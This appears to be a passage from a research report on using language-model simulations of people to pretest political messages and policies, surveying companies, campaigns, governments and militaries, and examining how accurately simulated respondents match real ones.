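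*Conclusion:* as simulations become more accurate they become more dangerous, and the targets may never learn that anyone used one.

Argyle and colleagues, who invented silicon sampling, warned in 2022 that models with enough fidelity could help somebody to "target human groups for misinformation, manipulation, fraud, and so forth". Within a month, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted the warning in *Import AI 305*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2022). He ranked the paper among the most significant he had ever covered and imagined people using such models to "simulate large-scale information war and influence operations" before carrying them out online. Clark was speculating about GPT-3 and named nobody who was doing this. But the danger he identified is separate from the more familiar one of machines writing propaganda, because a state with plenty of human writers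 would still gain from knowing which of their drafts would work.

A motive is easy to find. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported American interest in machine-learning technology for propaganda campaigns overseas. The step from prediction to control is weaker, because prediction gives control only where people can be influenced, and a faithful model might show that nothing the user can say will shift the group.

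Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, make a version of the argument that doesn't require simulations to be very accurate. They grant that simulated subjects may do worse than focus groups and often be wrong, but they worry about the low cost and scale. In one study they cite, a language model classified 935 political advertisements in under two minutes for $18.46. The original work had cost $565.20, and the model's results correlated more strongly with experts' ratings. Classifying advertisements is easier than predicting how people will react to them, so the example is better evidence of the savings than of the danger.

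Some arithmetic helps to show when cheapness can make up for error. Suppose the real effects of a large stock of possible messages follow a bell curve, and that a test's scores have a correlation of *r* with those effects. A user tests *N* messages and picks the top scorer. On average its real effect will exceed that of a typical message by

*r* × *m*(*N*) standard deviations

where a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread and *m*(*N*) is the average highest value among *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A good panel of real people, with an *r* of 0.9, that tests ten messages gains about 1.39 standard deviations. A much poorer simulation, with an *r* of 0.5, that tests 1,000 messages gains 1.62. At 0.3 it gains only 0.97, and the two methods break even at roughly 0.43.

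These correlations are invented, but the formula shows what Chaudhary and Penn's argument depends on. The simulation may be wrong about most individual messages and still beat the panel if it ranks them somewhat better than chance. If *r* is zero, testing a million messages is no better than testing one. If the messages hardly differ in their real effects, choosing the best one gains little, whichever method is used.

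They also worry about systems that act on the predictions directly. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level by forming a plan and then writing messages to advance it. Chaudhary and Penn fear that somebody will combine this kind of strategic dialogue with simulated versions of the people it addresses. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a definite winner, so Cicero's success is only modest evidence that such a system would work in politics.

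### Danger through error, or no danger

Survey researchers tend to start with a more basic complaint, that simulated people don't answer as real people do. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Claudio Novelli, who studies digital ethics at Yale, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that language models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly. That is a serious fault in politics, where a few unusual people can change the opinions of the people around them.

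1. Simulated answers differ from real ones in ways that the output doesn't reveal.
2. Users who trust them will therefore sometimes choose the wrong message or policy.
3. Users who don't trust them will ignore them and gain nothing.

*Conclusion:* simulations give nobody dependable power, and they do harm wherever people believe them.

Belief in simulated results can spread well beyond the original user. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes an Axios story that reported how much "people" trusted their doctors and nurses without saying that these people were language models run by the company Aaru. Another firm, the Public Sentiment Institute, added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so AI agents made up nearly a quarter of its sample. Luo and colleagues write that once a simulated result enters a policy record, officials may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate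 later models against it.

They also point out that nobody can check a forecast against events that never happened, the same difficulty as with Kennedy's Houston speech. This is less of a problem for messages, which a campaign can compare in a randomised trial, than for laws that take effect for everyone on the same day.

Inaccuracy is harmless only when the user suffers the consequences, and governments can often shift them onto other people. If a propagandist picks a useless slogan because simulated personas liked it, the mistake protects the people it was meant to influence. But if a police force concludes from a simulation that a show of force will calm a march, and it starts a riot instead, marchers and bystanders get hurt.

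One reply from advocates, published by the Ash Center at Harvard, is that AI agents can overcome the limits of old training data by reading current news before they answer, with each agent seeing the sources that the kind of person it simulates would see. This would help with events after a model's training ended, but it would not by itself correct a caricatured idea of how rural pensioners read the news. Park, who sells simulations, concedes that general-purpose models have stopped improving at imitating people even as they get better at problems with right answers. He adds that they have learned mostly from what people say, which often differs from what they do. Simile therefore collects behavioural data and trains its own models.

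Some sceptics object only to particular uses. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates measurement from forecasting. A poll meant to measure what voters think today has to be tied to something that exists, but an election forecast can use any model that works, even if nobody talks to a voter. Recht is baffled that people take silicon samples seriously, but on his distinction a synthetic survey could fail as a measurement and still be acceptable as a forecast. Novelli would let parties use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming and for testing messages when a mistake is small and reversible. He would not let them use these groups to decide on an alliance, or to learn how voters make sense of politics, since that depends on silences and embarrassment that a persona doesn't have. Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, also allows that simulated respondents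 may yield some useful predictions, even though they are fundamentally different from human beings.

### Wrong even if accurate

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* gives the most developed account of what would be lost if simulations replaced civic participation. The essay distinguishes two purposes of civic life: collecting people's preferences to produce decisions, and forming people who can govern themselves. If a simulation could predict every jury's verdict perfectly, courts could reach the same results sooner without jurors, but this would serve only the first purpose. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of 1830s America, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to err on points of law, but he valued them because they taught ordinary people to take responsibility for what they decided. Ancient Athens filled its executive council by lot, and most male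 citizens served a year on it, although a few professional administrators could have worked much faster.

1. Taking part in collective decisions has value beyond the information that it gives to whoever decides. It trains judgment, and it lets people contest the choice and share responsibility for it.
2. A simulation, however accurate, supplies only the information.
3. Officials who can get that information cheaply will ask real citizens less often.

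*Conclusion:* replacing citizens with models wrongs them or impoverishes them, even if every decision comes out the same.

Luo and colleagues describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. A dispute about what a society owes its members starts to look like a technical question once a simulation appears to answer it. Authority then moves to the modelling team and whoever commissioned the work, because legislators and residents can't examine the model well enough to argue with it. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that tight budgets could lead simulated consultation to gradually crowd out consultation with real people, which is slower.

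Fenwick McKelvey, the historian of political simulation, fits this view by temperament. He remarks that people have regarded politics as distinctly human in almost every other way, and he wants to put some politics back into computer modellers' picture of it. He also wants to challenge grand claims for the models, so part of his objection is that they don't work. Jill Lepore, who wrote the history of Simulmatics, now rejects the prospect of AI replacing democracy, according to Political Wire's notice of *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026).

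Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worries about feedback, because political leaders help to set what the public thinks about. If leaders get their picture of the public from AI and repeat it in speeches, she told Karpas, the resulting shared reality has something artificial at its core. She also acknowledges that human focus groups over-sampled white, educated, middle-class people and left out the poor and the rich, so leaders have never had access to true public opinion.

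That admission points to a limit of the whole argument. An ordinary poll doesn't train anyone in self-government either, and when a campaign replaces its pollster with personas, most people miss a phone call they would have declined anyway. The loss is real when simulation replaces active participation, such as sitting on a jury, speaking at a planning hearing or serving in a citizens' assembly. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a similar distinction in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* They want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions, but think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people find information and hold leaders to account.

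The third step is a prediction about officials, and it could be wrong. A council that had used simulated residents to weed out its worst ideas might bring better proposals to a real meeting. Whether it would still hold the meeting probably depends on whether the law requires one.

### Which views fit together

The view that testing will benefit the public and the view that its accuracy makes it dangerous both assume that simulations can predict how people respond, so anyone who accepts one has reason to take the other seriously. A company that tells customers its simulated people are good enough to guide major decisions can't easily tell regulators that they are too crude to misuse. Luo and colleagues accept both views. Supporters of the two views disagree about who will use the technology and whether anything can restrain them.

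Simulations could be dangerous because they are accurate or because they are wrong, and these two worries conflict only when they concern the same use at the same time. A simulation might rank advertising slogans well but fail completely to predict how a crowd will respond to riot police. It might also be poor this year and good in three years. Chaudhary and Penn hold both worries. They expect cheap simulations to serve propagandists despite the errors, and they fear that governments will fit laws to synthetic people instead of real ones. Critics who call simulations both worthless and powerful need to distinguish between uses or times, because a tool with no relation to real behaviour would not help a manipulator.

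The objection from democratic participation is compatible with the other three views because it doesn't depend on how well the simulation works. A person can consistently welcome pretests of vaccination reminders, fear pretests of propaganda, distrust simulations of unrest and oppose simulated juries. The only direct contradiction is between the strongest form of the sceptical view, that simulations help nobody with anything, and the two views that simulations will work.

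### The questions that divide them

Much of the dispute is about factual claims, some of which could be true without the others. If simulated people reproduced real people's opinions but not their responses to a message or policy, they would help pollsters but disappoint both reformers and propagandists. They might also respond realistically, yet add almost nothing to what a campaign already learns from cheap online experiments. The table lists each question and the answer each view depends on.

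| Question | Public benefit | Danger through accuracy | Danger through error, or no danger | Wrong even if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests messages on simulated people? | Mostly firms and public bodies that want to avoid mistakes | Propagandists and security services too, now or soon | People who trust the results enough to act on them; if nobody does, there is no danger | Governments and parties that would otherwise have asked real citizens |
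| Do simulated people hold the opinions of the people they stand for? | Yes, closely enough to expose bad ideas | Closely enough to tell groups apart | No, and users can't see where they go wrong | Any answer will do |
| Do they change as real people do? | Yes, for the decisions under test | At least well enough to rank messages better than chance | No | Any answer will do |
| How much power does the testing add? | A lot, mainly for users with good aims | A lot for users with bad aims, even if others gain as well | Little or none, and less than none for users it misleads | Enough convenience to tempt officials to stop consulting |
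| Can responses to policing and policy be simulated? | Yes for policy | Yes, including fear and defiance | No, and the public pays when officials think otherwise | Any answer will do |
| Is it wrong to test on simulated citizens even when it works? | No, if the decision serves the people simulated | It depends on the user's purpose | The question seldom arises, because it seldom works | Yes, where it takes the place of participation |
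| Which safeguards could work? | Modest ones, such as checks against real outcomes | Only those that reach private and secret use | Disclosure, and tests against real people before anyone relies on a result | Rules that keep real consultation and real votes in place |

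## Who tests messages on simulated people

Investigators have a chance of finding a covert propaganda campaign because it must eventually post something, but they have almost no chance of finding out that its messages were first tested on simulated people. Anyone with a language model can privately ask 1,000 personas which of two slogans they prefer. The public record therefore overrepresents those who want to be known for running simulations, mainly companies looking for customers and governments that publish what they build.

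The evidence in that record is uneven. A few organisations have used a simulation for a stated purpose, and more have bought or tried one. The US military has requested one. For some of the users who worry people most, the only evidence is an allegation or a research proposal.

### Companies and their customers

The clearest case is commercial. In autumn 2025 CVS Health, an American pharmacy and insurance company, used 400,000 simulated people to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. It bought the service from Simile, which Joon Sung Park runs. Simile calls its respondents "agentic twins", but most were probably built from less information than the two-hour interviews Park and his colleagues gave their research participants, since the payments alone would have come to $24 million at $60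 a person.

Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Dina also names the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as clients. CFi.CN's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, lists CVS's venture arm as an investor in the July round. CVS is therefore a less independent reference than it looks, because it gains if Simile's reputation grows.

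Simile puts its own accuracy at 85 to 99 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple guess would score. A simple guess did nearly as well as YN-mini, for example.

Aaru, Simile's best-known rival, works from public and licensed data instead of long interviews, so it can assemble a population quickly. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, values Aaru at nearly $1 billion and names McDonald's and the accounting firm EY as customers. For EY, Aaru repeated a complex piece of research in a day and got results close to the original. This saved time, but it was a weaker test than a forecast because the answers already existed. Huxiu makes the same point about the industry in general and cites Aaru's wrong forecast of the 2024 US election.

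Aaru's other public embarrassment was the March 2026 Axios story about trust in doctors and nurses. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* recounts the resulting criticism that the story could mislead readers. This labelling failure doesn't show whether Aaru's numbers were right, because nobody had asked real people the same questions.

Older polling firms have entered the market too. YouGov (2026) advertises a product called Parallax, in which AI twins answer a client's questions immediately and members of its human panel check the answers within 30 minutes. The advertisement shows only that the product is on sale. A client who wanted to keep a message secret could not use the service as advertised, because the panel members would see the message.

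All these firms sell mainly to businesses that want to test products, brands and advertising. Artificial Societies, a British start-up that Huxiu also describes, sells multi-agent simulations that show clients how a marketing idea spreads through a group. The same software would also work for political messages.

### Campaigns in the 2026 US elections

Republican strategists used simulated voters before the November 2026 congressional elections. The best account is Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026), which draws largely on conversations with people who work on campaigns. The strategists used Aaru to build groups of AI voters for a particular area, then polled them on a candidate or on President Trump's handling of an issue. They could also show the AI voters a campaign ad and get a prediction of how real voters might respond.

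A second platform, MiroFish, is closer to a forecasting tool. An operative loads polls and news stories and asks how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, would affect what voters do. To answer this kind of question in 1960, Simulmatics had to write a separate rule for each type of voter.

The strategists told Axios that Aaru does a good job of working out what the voters in an area look like, and that it is much faster and cheaper than a poll. Neither point is about the accuracy of its answers, which a busy campaign has little chance to check. In a test on 14 Senate races, synthetic surveys missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people.

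None of this shows how many campaigns ran simulations or how much weight they gave the results. The strategists did not identify an advertisement that a campaign changed because simulated voters disliked it. In a March 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. Those figures cover every use of AI, including writing emails and making videos, so they do not measure how many consultants used simulated voters.

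The same Axios account describes tools that do not simulate people. EyesOver, which Republican strategists also like, scans social media for trends in what real people are posting. One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. A campaign could use EyesOver to find a complaint, test replies on simulated voters, and have an AI agent phone real voters with the one that tested best. Axios did not report that any campaign had done this.

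Democrats moved more slowly, partly because many worried about privacy and their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. This does not rule out simulating people, since Gemini can also play a persona.

Campaigns would probably try simulated voters whether or not they worked. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has followed campaign technology since 1996, told Karpas that campaigns are on an "eternal quest" for a tool to match the right message to the right audience. Researchers already expect parties to use synthetic focus groups, and *Fake Plastic Voters*, by Claudio Novelli and his colleagues, offers guidance on when they may. A party risks little if the tool turns out to be useless, because it can still buy ordinary polls.

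### Singapore's Echo

Among governments, Singapore has published the most detailed example. *Before It Goes Public*, an article published on 11 September 2026 by the state technology agency, GovTech Singapore, describes an app called Echo. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans respond to it. The app also examines pictures. As a warning, GovTech cites a British lockdown poster from January 2021 that showed women teaching, cleaning and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

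GovTech built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups so that their responses would draw more on opinions Singaporeans had expressed and less on a language model's stereotypes. This also addresses duplicated work between agencies. One agency spends months recruiting and interviewing a focus group, but the findings stay with the team that paid for them, and another agency with a similar problem starts from nothing.

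The team tried Echo on a sample announcement from the Budget. It concerned a top-up of $2 billion, in Singapore dollars, for a scheme under which the state helps employers pay for raises to workers earning up to $3,000 a month. The top-up would last three years. Two of the personas objected in different ways:

- The owner of a small business complained about cost, regulation and finding staff.
- A "critical intellectual" asked what would change in the structure of the economy once the three years of support ended.

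GovTech sensibly distinguishes between the two. Officers might answer the owner by explaining more clearly what help employers get and when. The intellectual's question concerns the policy itself, so better wording will not answer it, and somebody may have to raise it with the people who designed the scheme.

Employers had already made the owner's complaints in earlier focus groups, so Echo retrieved what the government knew and applied it to a new draft. That is useful when the officer writing the draft has never seen the transcripts. A well-read colleague could have asked the intellectual's question. The published example doesn't show Echo finding an objection that people inside the government would have missed and people outside it then raised, which would be the most convincing test.

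GovTech Singapore tells officers that the personas do not represent public opinion and that their reactions are hypotheses to examine. It says the aim is to improve focus groups without reducing the number of conversations with the public. Echo also does not try to estimate a treatment effect, so officers can't use it to predict how many more people one draft will win over than another.

The article describes early testing on a sample text, so Echo appears to be a pilot. Officers ask it for possible objections, so a silly one wastes only a few minutes. But an officer could also keep rewording an unpopular measure until the personas stopped raising objections, without fixing the measure itself. GovTech advises sending some objections back to the policymakers, but officers decide whether to do so.

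### Other governments

Examples from other governments are harder to find. eWEEK reported in December 2025 that public institutions were increasingly using AI to anticipate how communities would react, with examples such as rural voters and climate legislation, but it named no government or agency that had done so. Such claims may be true, but they are weak evidence without a named agency and project.

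Electric Twin, a British company that simulates audiences, is keen to sell to the state. Ben Warner, who advised Boris Johnson on data during the pandemic, co-founded it with Alex Cooper, a former director of mass testing at the health department. Simon Case, once the country's most senior civil servant, has joined the board. *Permission to go*, a July 2026 interview in Government Transformation, repeats the company's claim that its simulated audiences are 96 per cent accurate and 100,000 times faster than ordinary surveys, but does not explain how the company measured accuracy.

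Despite these connections, Warner describes the British government as a difficult customer. Suppliers have to get onto approved lists and fill in long procurement documents, and the interview mentions no department that has bought the product. He suggests that the energy department could use it to look for a policy's side effects, and that the Treasury could test measures it can't discuss publicly in advance because the news would move markets.

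The Treasury example is the stronger of the two because the alternative to a simulation there would be no test at all. Warner's own experience supports it. During the first lockdown, his team used emergency rules to buy survey data on how people were behaving, but it could no longer do so by the second and third. On other projects, he heard that there was no time for a survey. Without survey data, officials would be comparing a simulation with guesswork, so they would be more tempted to use a mediocre simulation and would have nothing to check it against.

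### What the US Special Operations Command has asked for

The strongest evidence of military interest is a US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) document that Biddle reported on in August 2025. It lists technology SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years, including cameras, sensors, directed-energy weapons and AI for Military Information Support Operations, the military's term for efforts to influence foreign audiences.

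In part of the request, SOCOM says it wants to "brainstorm and test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups". It also wants "comprehensive models of entire societies", on which planners could try out different scenarios. In this report's terms, it is asking for digital twins and multi-agent simulations to pretest influence operations. SOCOM states that purpose explicitly, which is rare in this field.

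The document lists what SOCOM wants and doesn't prove that anyone has built such a system. A procurement office may ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If anything, the request suggests that SOCOM did not have satisfactory models of whole societies in 2025. Joint Forces Command had paid for a very similar project, the Sentient World Simulation, in the 2000s, and the military evidently still wanted such a system after that project ended. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, said that the military would need AI to understand how "the population is thinking".

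Other items on the list suggest how SOCOM might use the results. It wants software that reads online discussion, replies to posts and can "suppress dissenting arguments". It also wants to examine the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages, and to write messages aimed at those individuals. Simulating such a critic would be a natural next step, although the passages Biddle quotes don't connect the two requests.

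Dan Lessard, a SOCOM spokesman, replied that people would oversee the systems and make the decisions, and that the operations do not target the American public. US law and Pentagon policy generally forbid propaganda aimed at Americans, though posts written for foreigners can easily reach them. These assurances do not protect the foreign societies that SOCOM wants to model. The Pentagon could plausibly use such a tool for harmful ends. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had secretly run a social media campaign to undermine confidence in a Chinese Covid vaccine, which the World Health Organization had called safe and effective.

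Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former adviser to the Pentagon's policy office, expects planners to rely on AI most when they know least about a country, and to hear what they want to hear. A simulated population could make this worse by repeating a planner's wrong assumption through thousands of apparently independent people, so that it looks like a finding. Brooking also points out that earlier American efforts were poor even without AI. A network of accounts run by US Central Command had attracted little attention before researchers exposed it in 2022.

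### Research with military customers

Some of the research that SOCOM would need is under way. *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior*, an article on Military.com, describes the work of Svitlana Volkova, chief of AI at Aptima. She has worked on simulating social behaviour since at least 2017, including in programmes for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When it was still called ARPA, the agency hired Simulmatics for work in Vietnam.

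Volkova considers language models insufficient on their own, so she combines them with memory and other components. To make a group of agents resemble a real population, she aligns them with data from Telegram, VK and X, along with surveys and news. She warns that without this alignment, the agents fall back on the generic outlook of models trained on Western data. Her use of VK, a Russian social network, suggests an interest in Russian-speaking audiences.

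She calls validation (checking whether a simulation matches the real world) "totally understudied", especially for whole populations. Her own checks compare the topics that real and simulated users discuss, the feelings they express, how trends develop and who interacts with whom. These comparisons are reasonable, but they test something close to opinion fidelity, while a propagandist needs response fidelity. Measuring that requires comparing the simulation with the results of an actual message.

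The article describes research and gives no sign that a military unit has used it in an operation. Volkova's frankness about validation is some evidence that current methods are weak in this area, since people who sell to armed forces do not usually volunteer weaknesses.

### Li Bicheng and the Chinese military

The best-documented Chinese interest in this kind of simulation comes from Li Bicheng, who spent his career at research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) before becoming a professor at Huaqiao University. He still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA money, according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress.

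By 2016 Li was designing a system to produce and spread deceptive material for what he called "online public opinion struggle". In 2019 he wrote a paper with a researcher from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations. They complained that the PLA's automatic posts ignored differences of personality, occupation and age, so platforms easily spotted and deleted them. In effect they wanted personas for the senders, such as a fake account that convincingly resembles a middle-aged nurse. Li's early complaint concerned only hiding the propagandist, but much the same technology can simulate how a nurse would react to a message, which helps the propagandist choose what to say.

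His October 2020 paper, written with three co-authors, comes closer to pretesting. It proposes a model and a system for simulating how to "guide" public opinion online. "Guidance" is the usual official Chinese term for steering public opinion. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the paper as the blueprint for a single system that would write material and deliver it automatically. The paper appeared two years before ChatGPT, and it proposes a system rather than reporting on a simulated population that anyone has run.

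As of February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, including to simulate audiences. Possible explanations in the testimony include secrecy, slow adoption and a decision that the technology wasn't worth the trouble. Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that some people in the PLA were very likely ready to use generative AI this way. The models available to the PLA have improved greatly in the nearly three years since.

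Some military writers in China imagine something close to targeting by simulation: "precision cognitive attacks", in which AI analyses a person's preferences and produces material to suit. But most of the writings in the testimony, like the known cases, concern producing convincing posts in large numbers. Microsoft and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2023 that accounts promoting Chinese interests were using AI-made images and voices. OpenAI reported in 2024, as Biddle notes, that Chinese, Russian and Iranian groups had used its tools in covert campaigns, none of them very successful. These reports describe AI being used to write and illustrate material, and mention no simulated audience.

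China's censorship could make simulations that run on Chinese models less useful to the state. Chinese developers have to keep their public models within the Communist Party's line. A model trained this way may be bad at playing a Taiwanese voter who despises the party or a Chinese worker who is angry with it, and these are the people the party's propagandists would most want to understand. Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects political constraints to hurt the performance of Chinese models generally. The PLA could avoid this problem by using a foreign open model, which it almost certainly has the skill to do.

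### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is the Chinese company that has caused the most alarm. The American political scientist Brett Benson and the former US defence official Brett Goldstein warned in the *New York Times* in 2025 that it could scan public social media and produce propaganda tailored to particular targets. The newspaper's own report, which Biddle summarises, cited materials indicating that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected data on members of Congress and other influential Americans. It also reported that the company privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

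These accounts support a charge of profiling, but not of simulation. A profile is a file of facts about a person, such as a legislator's votes, friends and public remarks. It becomes a digital twin only when someone gives it to a model and asks how that legislator would respond to something new. GoLaxy may have taken this step, since the data would make it fairly easy, but neither the warning nor the report, as Biddle relates them, describes a simulated audience. The company's private claim of influence may be exaggerated, as sales pitches often are.

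Weak evidence of this kind can still have large effects, because each side uses it to justify its own programme. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation told Biddle that countering Chinese and Russian campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. PLA researchers widely believe that the United States has built or is building an AI system to subvert China, which a Chinese article from July 2023 called an "influence machine". Two years later, SOCOM's list gave that suspicion some support. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that calling such a system defensive changes nothing, because a system built to counter an opponent's propaganda can also be used to spread propaganda.

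### IO Factory, a simulator for defenders

Academic researchers have now openly simulated entire influence operations. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) was written to help people who study and defend against such campaigns. On a real network, outsiders seldom know which accounts belong to a campaign, and platforms restrict access to the data that might reveal it. In a simulation, researchers know who every operator is and can trace each post to every simulated person who saw it. A defender could use these records to check whether a detection method would have caught the campaign.

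The simulated network holds "civilians", who represent ordinary users, and operators, who pursue the campaign's goal. The program runs each population twice, once with operators and once without, and compares how far the civilians' beliefs move. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B generated what the simulated users wrote and did. It also rated each post that civilians saw for relevance, persuasiveness and the side it took.

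What happens next matters most for interpreting the results. The program never asks a civilian whether a post was convincing. It applies a formula that the researchers chose beforehand, under which one exposure to a post changes a belief by

Δ = *p* × τ × *u* × *r* × λ × *d* × γ

Here *p* is the judge's rating of the post's persuasiveness, γ is the judge's confidence, τ is the civilian's trust in the source, and *u* is a weight for how readily the civilian changes belief. The factor *r* shrinks when the same civilian sees the same post again, *d* is the direction of the change, and λ sets how fast the belief can change. Beliefs lie on a scale from 0 to 10.

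In an invented example, a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian's trust is 0.6, the judge's confidence is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and the remaining factors are 1. The civilian's belief moves by 0.024, for instance from 5 to 5.024. If the researchers had set λ to 0.2, the same post would have moved the same civilian's belief by 0.048.

The main experiments used 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, with 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two designs. In one, the operators tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects in the same campaign. In the other, they tried to lower trust in public institutions.

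| Belief | Change beyond the run without operators | Share of measured exposures that changed the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | up 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Trust in Russia | up 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Trust in public institutions | down 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three changes went the way the operators wanted and were too consistent across the runs to be chance. But they were small, at 1 to 3 per cent of the scale, even with one operator for every ten civilians. Matching that ratio in a country of 50 million people would take five million accounts. Civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects, yet the two beliefs moved by almost the same amount. At least in the simulation, how often people wrote about a topic was a poor guide to how far their beliefs about it moved.

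Olejnik and colleagues used a larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, to show that the software works at that size. Their evidence about beliefs comes from the smaller runs, and they state that none of it estimates persuasion in the real world. They also warn that the judge's ratings are not ground truth and that other language models might behave differently in the same roles.

IO Factory is therefore much less useful to a propagandist than its subject suggests. Someone who used it to choose between two campaigns would learn which one scored better under the researchers' formula. To find out which would influence actual Taiwanese or American voters, they would have to replace the formula with something that tracks how those voters respond.

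## Do simulated people hold the opinions of the people they stand for?

Companies that sell simulated people usually give their accuracy as a single percentage or range, such as Electric Twin's 96 per cent or Simile's 85 to 99. Researchers have at least five ways of scoring how well simulated opinions match real ones, and the same simulation can do well on one and badly on another. Published studies that seem to contradict each other often use different scores, or give the simulation very different information about each person.

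### Five measures

Suppose a town polls its residents about a new tram line, and somebody builds simulated residents to match them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Real residents | Simulated residents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall percentage | 52% in favour | 60% in favour | Error of 8 points |
| Spread of answers | Ratings of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 | Ratings of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 | Same average, about a quarter of the spread |
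| Gap between groups | 60% in the centre, 40% in the suburbs | 75% and 25% | Gap of 50 points instead of 20 |
| Correlation for individuals | Four people give ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Their twins give 4, 5, 6 and 7 | Perfect correlation, though every rating is 2 too high |
| Accuracy relative to people's own consistency | People repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later | Twins match 68% of the first answers | 68 ÷ 80 = 85% |

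Errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall percentage, which is the figure a newspaper would print. If the centre and the suburbs have equal populations, the simulation in the third row gets the town's total right, at 50 per cent, even though its figures for both areas are badly wrong.

Correlation measures whether a simulation can tell people apart, which is separate from how accurately it predicts their answers. A simulation that gave all four people in the fourth row a rating of 3.5 would be off by 1 point on average, making it more accurate than the twins, but it would be useless for finding out who likes the tram.

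The last measure is the easiest to misread because dividing by people's own consistency, though reasonable, raises every score. If 60 per cent of the residents' answers are the most popular answer to each question, someone who knows nothing about the residents and always picks the popular answer scores 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. The twins' score of 85 per cent is 10 points higher than that.

### What an interview adds

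The favourable evidence starts with the GPT-3 voting study by Argyle and colleagues, in which, according to Verasight, simulated voters chose the same candidate as the real ones 90 per cent of the time. Voting is about the easiest thing to predict, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Verasight adds that the news and encyclopaedias used to train a model may cover the elections it is asked to predict, so a test on past elections can't distinguish prediction from recall. The study did show that a general text-predicting program could match most real voters' choices without special training on surveys.

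Park and colleagues have produced the strongest results since then. In 2026 they reran their simulations of 1,052 interviewed Americans on Claude Opus 5.5, using 150 questions from the General Social Survey about politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. They withheld each person's answer to the question being tested and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's real answer |
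|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Persona from a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Persona from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Twin from the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin from the two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from interview and survey together | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most popular answer is about 20 points less accurate than people are at repeating their own answers. Demographic details close roughly 5 per cent of that gap, while the interview and survey together close 67 per cent. This is a worrying result for anyone who buys cheap synthetic surveys, because personas generated from census tables contain little beyond demographic details. Such personas may still get some group totals right, but they predict individuals' answers hardly better than guessing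 the majority view.

The transcript contains the answer to about one question in ten, even though the interviewer was asking about something else, and the model can infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. Cutting a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1 per cent, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well. Replacing the transcript with bullet points gave 68.7 per cent, which suggests that the facts matter more than the person's way of speaking.

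The improvement did not extend to five economic games that participants played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. No simulation predicted their choices better than guessing the average for each game, and the twins with interviews and surveys did no better than the demographic personas. People's accounts of themselves seem to predict their survey answers well but not what they do with money.

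Three members of the team co-founded Simile and a fourth holds equity in it, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The team has not released the interviews, to protect participants, so outsiders can't rebuild the most interesting twins and have to rely on a group with money at stake.

### Nineteen new studies of digital twins

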